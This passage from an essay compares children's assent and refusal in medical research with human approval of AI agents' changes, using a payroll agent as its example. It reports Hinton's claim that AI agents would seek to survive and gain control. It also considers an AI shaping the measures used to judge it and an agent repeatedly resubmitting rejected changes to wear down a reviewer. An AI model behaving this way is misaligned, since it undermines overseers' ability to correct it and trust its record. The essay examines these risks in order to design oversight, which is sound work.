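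Conitzer gives several reasons why the gap between people and AI may be smaller than his analogy suggests. AI may not have much further to go, and may come to understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that AI will stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. He finds it more realistic that AI will far outdo people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its understanding remains worse in others. It might also imitate people very well with only a shallow grasp of what it is doing, or be able to build a superintelligence without being one. Even an AI far more intelligent than people might not know what it is like to be human, in which case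 people would still have some information that it needed.

Unlike the ants, children and overseers can also ask questions in a shared language. A ten-year-old can ask what a placebo is, and ask again if the answer makes no sense. Adults often explain infection to children by talking about germs, which gives a child an incomplete idea of infection but is enough for her to understand why she should wash her hands. There may be important things that no series of simpler explanations can convey. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics hints at this, since people have made little progress in a century towards understanding it intuitively. Yet physicists calculate with it and test its predictions, so people can check some things that they don't understand intuitively.

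### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton compares people to much younger children. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying of AI systems, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expected any intelligent AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thought people were mistaken to try to dominate such systems and that developers should instead give them "maternal instincts". The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

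He explained in an interview with Zhao (2025) that this control works because evolution shaped mothers so that they can't bear the sound of their babies crying. In the terms of research ethics, the baby can dissent strongly but can't assent. She can make it known that something is wrong without understanding what, and her mother will try to fix it. But a mother will also take a screaming baby to be vaccinated. "Control" therefore overstates the baby's power, since she influences how much attention she gets but has almost no influence over what her mother decides.

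The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, called the idea "the wrong way to frame it", according to zhangxinyue (2025). She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection could be extended to say that Hinton's picture infantilises people. A good mother brings up her baby to manage without her, but in Hinton's picture the babies never grow up. The people he compares to babies are also already adults, with responsibilities to one another. The finance officer answers to the employees for their wages, and she can't do that just by showing distress, as a baby does, when something feels wrong.

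The philosopher Pettit, whose work Rost applies to AI, would object even if the mother were never unkind. He defines freedom as the absence of anyone with an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they use it. Rost also considers the view that authority can rest on a duty to act in someone's interest, as a trustee's does. This view doesn't suit a maternal AI, because it requires that people can judge how well the trustee is doing and end the arrangement, and a baby can do neither.

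Hinton could answer that dignity is secondary. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told the Las Vegas audience. If those are the only options, most people would choose to be parented. But someone who can still reject an AI's work and switch it off has other options, so his argument doesn't justify giving up that authority now.

Others doubt that developers could build such a system. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. This weakens Hinton's argument, because that biology was present in his only example of the arrangement working, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could produce reliable care. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 Hinton himself asked whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its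 own code. A year earlier he had said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

### Institutions and reasons people can follow

Adults give valid consent to many things they don't fully understand, and some philosophers attribute this to the institutions around them. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, discusses AI services that change how they operate after a user has agreed to the terms. Users can't know when they agree what they are consenting to in the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to such services is impossible. Yet people are equally ignorant in some other settings where their consent seems valid. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being fully informed if institutions protect the person's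 autonomy.

The asthma trial may be an example. It is being run because nobody knows whether the drug works, but the parents can rely on the committee's review and withdraw their daughter later. In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) likewise argue that patients' autonomy depends heavily on what other people know. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss Daniel Villiger's argument for accepting consent to treatments that change patients in ways they can't anticipate.

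For the finance officer, the institutional approach shifts attention from what she knows to the company's safeguards, such as whether she can reverse the change next week, whether someone independent tests it, and whether the agent needs fresh approval to alter the calculation again. These safeguards may not be enough. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance can undermine a person's consent while leaving her decision autonomous. If he is right, protecting the officer's autonomy doesn't guarantee that her consent is valid. Pozen and Levinson (2026) classify legal strategies for strengthening consent or coping with its failure, and they question whether these strategies protect vulnerable people well enough.

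Institutions need people who can judge what they supervise. Rost's example of this working is a central bank, which may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its officials, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together if a system were far more capable than everyone overseeing it, because they all depend on somebody being able to evaluate the system's performance. Adding a second committee wouldn't help much if neither committee could follow the system's proposals.

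Rost is writing about a superintelligence with a role in government, and governments owe people reasons as well as good results. In Rost's summary, John Rawls required that citizens be able to understand and reasonably accept the justifications for political power, while Jürgen Habermas required that laws come out of genuine deliberation among free and equal citizens. An AI whose reasoning nobody could follow would fail Rawls's test. Even an AI with clear reasons would fail Habermas's, because it would be imposing rules from outside the deliberating community. Parents also fail both tests when they send a child to bed, but most people accept this because childhood is temporary. Treating adult citizens the same way would be a much bigger step than comparing one officer to a child over one piece of code.

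Sometimes, however, people can't follow a decision only because its workings are hidden from them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the workings secret. The court required that judges be warned about the program's limitations, and it allowed the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost calls COMPAS opaque but not incomprehensible, because people could have understood its simple statistical model if they had been able to see it. Reasoning would be incomprehensible only if people couldn't follow it even with full access. The payroll code is likewise opaque to the officer but not incomprehensible, since a programmer could explain it to her.

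When people can't evaluate an AI's reasons, they might judge it by its track record instead. On Joseph Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand its reasoning. The officer could therefore judge the agent by whether its last fifty changes led to correct payments. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI in government. But a vastly more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it, and then a good record would have the same weakness as the child's answer to the babysitter.

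### When an AI explains treatment to a child

A child faces both problems at once if a hospital uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to explain treatment. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a fictional eleven-year-old, Emily, whose spine is curving despite two years in a brace. Her surgeons recommend spinal fusion. Her father agrees, her mother wants to continue with the brace, and Emily is afraid of losing the flexibility she needs for gymnastics. She goes quiet in appointments, but at home she asks the hospital's system whether she will be able to carry her school backpack, and it helps her list questions for the surgeon. Her parents use the system separately, and staff can read the transcripts. After several weeks, the family chooses surgery.

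Allen and colleagues had ChatGPT explain an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera on a thin tube, to a child of eight and a child of twelve. They present the results as examples of fitting an explanation to a child's age. ChatGPT told the twelve-year-old that most people don't feel pain and that the procedure might feel a little weird. It told the eight-year-old that she might get sleepy "so it doesn't hurt at all". Neither explanation mentions a risk, and the older child's describes the procedure as "quick and safe". ChatGPT made the simpler explanation more reassuring as well, and an eight-year-old is less likely than a twelve-year-old to notice this.

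Allen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a child refuses. They distinguish persuasion, which gives a person reasons, from coercion, which uses threats or force, and from manipulation, which manages information or exploits psychological biases. A doctor may reason with a hesitant child before the child decides, but prompting a competent young person to reconsider after an informed refusal is harder to defend. Software makes the problem worse because a doctor has other patients to see, while a program can keep asking indefinitely and adjust its approach each time. Allen and colleagues say that repeated prompting would probably be coercion. That doesn't quite fit their definition, since the program threatens nobody, but they are right that it could get agreement by wearing the child down. An AI agent that resubmitted a rejected payroll change every hour in new words could wear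 down a reviewer in the same way. A sensible rule might allow an agent to resubmit a rejected proposal only if its substance or the facts have changed.

Allen and colleagues would give the model a supporting role. Parents, clinicians and sometimes courts would keep making the decisions they make now, and the model would not settle disputes. It would tell families at the start that the paediatrician can see their conversations, which a clinician must review and follow up in person. The model should also flag signs of trouble, including open anxiety or reluctance, hesitant answers, repeated questions about the same risk, and a request to delete earlier answers after a talk with the family. Any one of these may mean nothing, so the system should look for patterns over several conversations. An approval system could watch for similar signs, such as an officer opening the same warning three times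 before she clicks.

These are ethical proposals, and Allen and colleagues call for research on how families would use such systems. But they show why an independent reviewer can make up for a large gap between the explainer and the listener. Emily can't tell whether the model has described spinal fusion correctly, but her surgeon can. The finance officer would be in much the same position if a programmer reviewed the agent's code and summary. This stops working when the surgeon or programmer can't evaluate the AI's proposal either.

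## Written rules on agreement, refusal and overruling

Researchers enrol children in studies without having settled why a child's answer matters, and regulators and medical bodies have still had to decide who asks whom, in what order, and whose refusal stops a study. The resulting rules are good evidence of what experienced people could agree on, but much weaker evidence of what works, because a committee can adopt a sensible-sounding rule without comparing it with any other, and researchers may not follow it.

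### The American rules, step by step

The American rules, which read almost like instructions, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017). They cover research that HHS conducts or funds. HHS amended them in 2024 to fit changes in its general rules on human research. The FDA has parallel rules for medical products.

The ethics committee must first put the research into a category. If the risk is minimal, the committee can approve the study once it is satisfied with the plans for asking the parents and the child. If the risk is higher, a direct benefit to the child must justify it. Without a direct benefit, the committee can accept only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the research must resemble what the child already goes through and produce results that are vitally important for understanding or treating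 her condition. The committee can refer a study it can't approve to the Secretary of HHS if the study addresses a serious problem in children's health. The Secretary must consult experts and let the public comment before deciding.

The FDA gives examples of a minor increase over minimal risk, such as taking a bone marrow sample with a local painkiller. It also tells committees to count only benefits from the treatment being studied. Otherwise, a researcher could justify a risky procedure by offering every child a free physical examination.

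The rules require more parental agreement when the child has less to gain. One parent's permission can be enough for research that is minimally risky or may benefit the child. In the other categories, both parents must agree, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.

Sometimes parents are the wrong people to ask, for example in a study of neglected or abused children. The committee can then waive parental permission, but it must replace it with another protection. When children in the care of the state take part in the riskier categories of research that offer them no benefit, the committee must also require that each child have an advocate who acts in the child's interests and has no ties to the researchers.

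If the committee thinks the child is capable of assent, the researchers then ask her, and silence doesn't count as a yes. In its guidance, HHS suggests giving adolescents much the same information as adults. For younger children, it recommends an accurate picture of what taking part will be like, including how long it will last and whether it will hurt. HHS generally wants researchers to ask the parents first, especially when the risk is more than minimal. But in something like a school study of how children respond to music, it says researchers could ask the children first and send the willing ones home with a form for their parents.

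If the committee requires assent and the child refuses, her refusal prevails over her parents' permission. But the committee can let the study go ahead without assent if the children are too limited in their abilities to be consulted, if the study offers an important direct benefit that they can't get elsewhere, or if the rules would let it waive an adult's consent in the same circumstances. In the FDA's version, this last ground requires that the study pose minimal risk, that it be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver not harm the children's rights or welfare. Researchers should also tell the children more afterwards where appropriate.

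So these rules protect a child's objection only while the researchers need her agreement, and the committee can waive that need. Nelson, a specialist in the ethics of research with children, complained in Clinical Research News' *Assent Process For Pediatric Trials An 'Experiment For All Of Us'* (2022) that researchers can set assent aside and also fail to respect a child's dissent, even when she is deathly afraid of blood tests.

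### The asthma trial with and without a benefit

In the ten-year-old's asthma trial, the committee would probably put the drug in the category for research with a direct benefit. If the placebo is a pill taken for a short time, the FDA would generally call it minimal risk. Repeated dummy injections would be harder to approve, because their risk might be more than a minor increase over minimal risk. If the committee decides that the extra blood draws carry more than minimal risk, both parents may have to agree.

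Suppose they do, and the girl says no. Whether her refusal stands depends on how important the possible benefit is to her. If her inhaler controls her asthma, the committee would have little reason to waive her assent. If she has been in intensive care twice this winter and nothing else has helped, the committee might consider the benefit important, and the drug may be available only in the trial. Even then, the committee would be overruling her for a one-in-two chance of getting a drug that may not work.

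The rule's wording makes this case more awkward, because the committee has to find that a particular "intervention or procedure" offers the benefit, but the waiver then applies to the research as a whole. Read literally, a waiver granted for the drug would also cover the extra blood samples, which don't benefit her. A committee that already judges each procedure separately could avoid this by letting her refuse the samples and still have the drug, if the researchers can do without the samples.

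The researchers might instead want to know only how quickly a child's body clears the drug. The girl would then take one dose and give blood several times that afternoon. According to the FDA, most studies like this are too short to benefit participants directly. With good enough safety information, a single dose might still count as a minor increase over minimal risk. The committee would also have to find that the afternoon resembled her usual asthma care and that the result was vital for treating the disease. Both parents would normally have to give permission.

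This time, the committee can't overrule a girl who is capable of assent, because the study offers no benefit that would justify a waiver and is too risky to qualify for one as minimal-risk research. If she says no, she doesn't take part. Silently holding out her arm because a nurse told her to doesn't count as assent.

A classmate who neither had asthma nor was at risk of it couldn't join under this category, even if she and her parents wanted her to. The girl's refusal can keep her out of a study that the committee has approved, but a risk that is unacceptable stays that way even if everyone agrees to it.

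### Where other rules differ on refusal

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out principles that doctors adopted for medical research everywhere. *Research Involving Vulnerable Persons and Groups* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), sets out more detailed international guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), usually called the Clinical Trials Regulation, is binding law on trials of medicines. Its rules on children are in the chapter *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*.

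| Rules | Whose refusal counts | When adults may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Federal Regulations | A child whose assent the committee requires | When the committee has waived assent |
| World Medical Association | A person who can't consent but can assent | No stated exception |
| CIOMS | Any child who deliberately objects | When she needs a treatment available only in research, it has a clear prospect of benefit, and her doctor and parent think it the best option |
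| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | A child who can form an opinion and assess the information | No stated exception |

The European rule seems the most protective of children who can assess information about a trial, since an investigator must respect such a child's refusal even if the drug might help her. The directive it replaced told investigators only to consider that refusal. The rule doesn't protect a terrified four-year-old, who can't assess the information. CIOMS would count her objection if it is more than the crying or flinching that an infant shows at almost anything unpleasant, but it would let adults overrule her in the circumstances given in the table. The two approaches roughly match the capacity-based and distress-based models that Waligora and colleagues found, and each lacks a protection that the other provides.

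The World Medical Association uses "must" for seeking a person's assent but "should" for respecting dissent in the same paragraph, so its position is less definite than it first appears. Doctors who overruled a child for her own good could perhaps argue that "should" allows exceptions, although the association doesn't list any.

If the girl with severe asthma refused a drug she could get only in the trial, an American committee could have waived the requirement for her assent before she refused. Under the CIOMS guidelines, her parents and doctor could together overrule her. In a European trial, the investigator would have to accept her refusal if she could assess the information. Experts wrote these rules with similar cases in mind, but they disagreed about this one, which is the hardest.

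CIOMS also considers parents who want their child to stay in a study against the child's wishes, sometimes for their own reasons. A researcher who believes that taking part isn't in the child's best clinical interest must overrule the parents, so the child's protection doesn't depend entirely on the person who gave permission.

CIOMS makes it harder to overrule an adult who can't consent than to overrule a child. For the adult, earlier research must have demonstrated a significant benefit, while for a child a clear prospect of benefit is enough. CIOMS doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that so little testing has been done in children that requiring a demonstrated benefit would often be too strict.

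### What AI developers and legislators have written

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave and address similar questions about explanation and refusal. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a revision of its document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

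According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec calls for models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and where they are uncertain, and to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A payroll agent that met these standards would admit the gaps in its tests, but the standards don't settle how much else it should tell the finance officer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The payroll case seems to be one where a worked example would help.

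On refusal, OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The document also ranks the people who give instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains why the company wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

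A chain of command determines which instruction the agent should follow when two conflict, while the research rules begin with the person who may be harmed and specify when others can overrule her. The officer's rejection would probably bind the agent if the company had set it up to wait for her approval. If the company had set it up to install changes automatically, it is less clear that a user's objection would be enough to stop it. The company would have to write its own rule on who, if anyone, can install a change that the officer has rejected.

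Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Researchers respect a child's refusal for her sake, even though they probably understand the study better than she does. Anthropic's reason for respecting an overseer's decision is based on doubts about the AI, so it would apply even if the overseer had nothing personally at stake.

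Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the human oversight of high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A payroll agent that only repairs software might not count as high-risk. Even for a system that does, giving people the power to stop it doesn't require it to wait for them before acting. If the agent makes a faulty change before wages go out on Friday and the officer isn't told until Monday, her stop button comes too late to prevent the wrong payments.

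Article 14 comes closer to the research rules in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must then generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The American rules similarly call for a second parent's permission when a child faces extra risk for no benefit. In either case, a second person helps only if she is likely to notice different things from the first. Two officers who read the same misleading summary may well make the same mistake.

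### Putting limits on risk before the request

The research rules differ on refusal, but all of them limit risk in a way that doesn't depend on what the child understands. The World Medical Association, the most explicit, holds that doctors and researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, and that participants never are, even when they have consented. A child who misunderstands the asthma trial and says yes should therefore face only risks that independent people have found acceptable.

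This may be the most useful lesson for AI oversight, but the agreement among the rules is weaker support than it looks, because some of them draw on others. CIOMS quotes the Declaration of Helsinki, and the FDA cites both the Declaration and the American commission of the 1970s. The better argument for the lesson is that the officer can't read the code, so if her approval is the only safeguard, a mistake in the code can reach everyone's wages.

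To apply it, the company would set limits before the agent proposed anything. It might allow only changes that it can reverse within a day, test each one on a copy of last month's payroll, and block any that would change the total wage bill by more than a fixed amount. The officer would then decide whether the new overtime figures are right. Her approval couldn't override the limits, just as a parent's permission can't increase the maximum risk allowed in a study.

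The practice of judging each procedure separately would also be useful. The agent's several hundred lines might repair the overtime calculation and also shorten how long the system keeps its logs. The officer may approve both changes to get the valuable repair. A reviewer who separated them would see that the change to the logs does nothing for the employees and makes later mistakes harder to trace. The company could require the agent to submit unrelated changes separately.

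Limits of this kind need a baseline. In research with children, it is the ordinary life of a healthy child. For payroll, it might be the number and size of the errors the existing system makes in an ordinary month. This is only an analogy, and it would fail for a task nobody had done before, because there would be no earlier record to compare it with.

The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of the ethics committee. The World Medical Association expects a committee to have the authority to resist pressure from researchers and sponsors, enough resources and expertise, and at least one member of the public. The committee must approve a study before it begins and be able to suspend it later. OpenAI writes the boundaries in the Model Spec itself and trains its models to respect them. This would be like a drug company writing the rules for its own trials and deciding whether it had followed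 them. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider also carries out the assessment required before a system goes on the market.

Outside review answers part of this objection. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute test some of the most capable models and publish findings about what they can do. These organisations may discover dangers that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. But they often depend on developers for access, and they can't forbid a release as an ethics committee can forbid a study. They also examine a model in general, so an evaluator who finds that it rarely misbehaves hasn't looked at this company's overtime rules or the code due to run on Friday.

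The objection is less serious for the company than for the developer. American institutions also designate the research ethics boards that review their own studies, and a hospital's board may well include the researcher's colleagues. Most importantly, the person who wants to run the study doesn't get to approve it. A company can arrange something similar by giving the review to a programmer who didn't commission the change, has time to read it and can block it without asking the agent's manager.

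The programmer also would not have to examine every change from the beginning. An ethics committee approves a study once, and researchers then ask many children to join it. She could likewise approve a class of routine changes with fixed limits and examine individually only the changes outside it. The World Medical Association also expects researchers to get the committee's approval before they amend a study. Similarly, an agent would have to go back to the programmer before asking the officer for a change that exceeds its limits.

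If the officer rejected a change, the agent should not be allowed to decide that she was mistaken. Under the American rules, the committee decides whether researchers can proceed without a child's assent, and CIOMS requires the child's doctor and parent to agree before anyone overrules the child. A company that wanted an exception for emergencies could adopt similar conditions, such as requiring that there be no other way to pay people correctly and that two people independent of the agent agree in writing. The overtime error wouldn't qualify, because the company could correct the affected wages by hand.

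## Tests of when children can decide for themselves

The European and American rules both depend on what a child is capable of, so someone has to assess each child. Doctors have mostly relied on their impressions. Some researchers have tried to replace these with a structured interview that different people would score the same way.

### An interview in four parts

Appelbaum and Grisso published the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) in 2001. They designed it for adults whose capacity is in doubt, and other researchers have used similar interviews with people who have dementia or schizophrenia. The interviewer explains a study one piece at a time, asks about each piece and scores the answers. The interview has four parts, which cover understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by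 a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) describes a version for children that takes 15 to 20 minutes.

To test understanding, the interviewer might tell the girl with asthma what the trial is for and ask, "Can you tell me in your own words what the doctors want to find out?" Appreciation is whether she applies the facts to herself. To test this, Koelch, Singer and colleagues (2009) asked children in *because I am something special*, "Do you think you will receive a sugar-pill?" To test reasoning, they asked, "Why did you decide to take part?" Hein and colleagues added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think, to see whether the child could foresee how the study would affect her daily life. For the last part, expressing a choice, she only has to give a clear answer to a question like "Do you want to take part?"

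Koelch and colleagues interviewed 19 German boys aged 7 to 15 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who had been invited to join a drug trial. Seventeen of them understood the visits, blood tests and side effects well, but 13 didn't understand that the main purpose was research. One ten-year-old explained correctly that neither he nor his mother nor the doctor would know when he was getting a sugar pill, but then said this would help show whether he needed medicine at all. None of the boys in the placebo trial understood that they had an even chance of getting the placebo, and they tended to think it would go to some other child. About half of the parents didn't grasp the significance of random assignment.

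An eight-year-old who turned the study down reasoned rather well, comparing the alternatives by their consequences, which is what the reasoning part tests. The study visits would clash with handball training and his grandmother's weekly visit, and he wanted to stay in his therapy group, where his friends were. The boys' one complaint about the interview was that the repeated questions were boring.

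### The Dutch study

Researchers need some other way of telling which children have capacity to find out whether the interview measures it, and no definitive one exists. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) used expert opinion. The study included 161 of 209 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for real studies at Dutch hospitals. Under the protocol, a researcher held the usual consent conversation with each family and recorded whether he thought the child was competent. Two experts watched a video of the conversation and judged the child themselves, and the three discussed any disagreement until they reached a verdict. Within 48 hours, someone else gave the child the MacCAT-CR interview, and three experts rated the recording.

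The experts judged 54 children not competent based on the ordinary conversation, and 61 were not competent based on their interview scores. The interview's accuracy score was 0.78, which means that if you picked one child the experts had judged competent and one they hadn't, the first would have the higher interview score about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That makes the interview useful but leaves plenty of room for error about an individual child, and some of the errors may be the experts'.

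Age predicted whether a child would pass the interview with an accuracy of 0.90. Competence was unlikely below 9.6 years and probable above 11.2. (The 9.6 comes from the original paper, but one of the group's later papers gives 9.2.) Ninety percent of the children who passed were older than 9.6, and ninety percent of those who failed were younger than 11.2. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years. Based on its published error rates, it would have misclassified about 29 of the 161 children, 19 younger ones who passed and 10 older ones who failed.

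The girl in the asthma trial is ten, so it is hard to tell from her age whether she would pass the interview. These are also the ages at which children pass the interview, and its results only partly matched the experts' verdicts.

### What else predicts the result

In *Key factors in children’s competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015), the same group looked for other influences on the interview verdicts. Age accounted for about 56 percent of the variation and IQ for another 13 percent. They entered age into the calculation first, so its share includes any variation that both age and the other factors could explain.

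Hein and colleagues found no sign that children who have lived with an illness understand decisions about it better than others of their age, although some writers expect them to. They suggested that chronic illness may also hold back a child's development, which would cancel out the benefit of experience. But they measured experience crudely, counting only how long a child had been ill and whether she had been in a trial before.

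Children invited to simpler studies passed more often, 31 out of 36 compared with 69 out of 125 for complex ones, but complexity added little once the researchers allowed for differences between the children. Risk seemed to make no difference. In a later paper, they suggested that children might therefore be able to make weightier decisions at the same age as lighter ones. The evidence for this is thin, because only 16 children were invited to a study in the highest risk group. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues also dispute the common view that dangerous decisions require more capacity. These results can't settle that dispute, because they don't show how well children ought to do before adults let them make a high-risk decision.

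Parents judged their children's competence more leniently than the experts did. Of the 61 children who failed the interview, 33 had parents who thought them competent. The parents may have been too optimistic, or they may have seen their children make sensible decisions at home with help that a hospital interview doesn't provide.

### A smaller study with different cut-offs

*Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the interview designed for treatment decisions. The 17 children in this pilot study might have inherited a heart disease, and doctors had offered them a genetic test. Children were unlikely to be competent below age 10.0 and probably competent above 11.8. The researchers based these ages on the experts' verdicts on the ordinary conversation, whereas the Dutch research study used the interview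 results. With so few children in the pilot, the difference of a few months between the two studies may mean nothing.

The disagreements are more informative. The experts judged 12 children competent from the ordinary conversation. All 12 also passed the interview, as did four others. All three experts who judged one nine-year-old boy from the ordinary conversation thought him incompetent, while all three who rated his interview thought him competent.

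Perhaps the interview was too easy. A test that nearly everyone passes does little to separate children who can decide from those who can't. But the interview also explains things in small steps and asks the child to talk, and a boy who says little while adults discuss his heart may do much better when asked directly. Capacity would then depend partly on the explanation, as trials of better consent materials also try to show. The experts' verdicts weren't a very firm standard, since all three agreed on only 8 of the 17 children.

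### Abilities that mature at different times

*Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) reviews when the abilities behind each part of the interview develop. Children can usually express a choice by about age five. Their ability to direct their attention matures between seven and ten, and by ten to twelve they can recall information about as well as adults. They can reason logically at six to eight, but their reasoning improves a lot between eight and eleven as they get better at using what they know. Appreciation requires abstract and hypothetical thinking, which keeps improving as working memory does.

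This seems to conflict with the Dutch study, in which the four parts behaved like measures of a single ability. Both can be true, because in a group aged six to eighteen the older children will tend to do better at everything, so the scores rise together even if the abilities mature years apart. The separate scores may still matter for a particular ten-year-old, who may understand every procedure but be unable to imagine getting the placebo herself.

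Children also don't get steadily better at making decisions as they grow up. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues describe Elsa, who has diabetes. At ten she managed her insulin pump with only general supervision from her parents. At twelve she started secondary school, didn't tell her new friends about her illness and often took the pump off. At fourteen she was in intensive care, though in the paediatrician's office she still agreed with everything.

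They explain this by distinguishing "cold" decisions, which people make calmly, from "hot" ones, which involve strong emotions or friends. In adolescence, the brain's response to rewards strengthens before its capacity for self-control has matured, so a teenager can reason like an adult when calm but take much greater risks when emotional or with friends. Joining a study is usually a cold decision because there is time to think, but taking the medicine every day at school may not be.

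### Consent from the age of twelve

In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) argued from these findings that children and their parents should both consent to research from the time the child turns twelve until adulthood. Children between ten and twelve could be assessed individually, as could older children whose capacity was in doubt. Testing everyone would burden patients and staff, while an age limit is clear and easy to apply.

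Dutch law already requires consent from both the parents and the child from the age of twelve, and Dutch evaluations found that disagreement between parents and children wasn't a concern. Under this arrangement, a competent twelve-year-old would get a full explanation and her own consent form. An American committee that can now waive her assent would presumably lose that power, though her parents could still keep her out of the research.

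The case for this is that a child who can understand a study and reason about it has the same claim to be asked properly as an adult who can. Her parents' consent protects her from the mistakes she may still make. Hein and colleagues also say that children above 11.2 years can decide about research about as well as adults, but their study included no adults. *Capacity to Consent to Research Among Adolescent-Parent Dyads in Rakai, Uganda* compared adolescents with their parents using the MacCAT-CR. Middle and late adolescents scored about as well as their parents, but early adolescents scored three points lower on average, which suggests that the youngest may need more help.

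A more basic objection is that no test can determine what score is good enough. Hein and colleagues accept that any pass mark is a value judgement. They also discuss the complaint that the interview rewards rational argument and neglects emotions and values. A child may reason well from things she cares about at twelve but won't care about at twenty. Appelbaum replied to a similar complaint about adults that emotions matter, but that someone should first show they can be tested.

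The strongest objection seems to be the one Spriggs describes, that even a perfect test of competence wouldn't establish who should have authority to decide. Buchanan and Brock, for example, would also weigh the child's well-being, her interest in learning to run her own life and her parents' interest in making decisions about her. Adults are allowed to make bad medical decisions partly because they are responsible for the consequences, and a twelve-year-old doesn't yet have that responsibility. This doesn't defeat the proposal, which leaves the parents with a veto, but Hein and colleagues need an argument about authority as well as their data.

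### When agreement counts as competence

*Children's competence to consent to medical treatment or research* (Hein, 2015) reports that before such tests existed, clinicians tended to judge a child competent if her decision matched their own view of what was best for her. Suppose the asthma doctors think joining the trial is sensible. If the girl says yes, they conclude that she has understood and record her agreement, but if she says no, they conclude that she hasn't understood and ask her parents to decide. Her answer can't change anything, although everyone may believe they are respecting it.

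*Pediatric oncologists' attitudes towards involving adolescents in decision-making concerning research participation* (2010) found that clinicians justified leaving adolescents out of discussions about research partly by saying that the adolescents were incompetent. Adolescents who are left out have no chance to show that they are competent.

The four-part interview helps because it examines how the child reached her decision, but adults still score the answers and may find reasons more convincing when they like the conclusion. In the Dutch study, 48 of the 64 children who chose to take part passed, compared with 34 of the 62 who declined. That isn't good evidence of bias, because the difference added little once the researchers allowed for age, IQ and other factors. Still, a simple precaution would be to have someone score understanding and reasoning without hearing the final choice.

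Who asks the questions also matters. In Koelch and colleagues' study, the investigators running the drug trials did the interviews. Every child and parent was judged competent to join on clinical grounds, but the formal scoring raised doubts about some of them. Hein and colleagues used separate interviewers.

### A test for the finance officer

Hein and colleagues treat a person's competence as specific to the task. If the same is true of oversight, the company could test the finance officer on each type of change she has to approve, and send the types she can't judge to someone who can. Asking whether she is competent to supervise AI in general would make little sense. These suggestions are an inference from research on children, and nobody has shown that such a test would reduce payroll errors.

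For changes to overtime, someone independent could prepare a few past or invented cases, some containing mistakes, and explain them to her with the same kind of summary the agent provides. The questions might look like this:

| Part | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What will happen to someone who goes part-time on the 15th? | She repeats the summary but can't work out the pay |
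| Appreciation | Could this be one of the changes that is wrong, even though its tests passed? | She says that happens to other companies |
| Reasoning | What would make you reject it, and what would you do about Friday's wages? | She can't think of anything that would change her mind |
| Expressing a choice | Do you approve it, reject it or want someone else to decide? | Her answer changes when the same facts are reworded |

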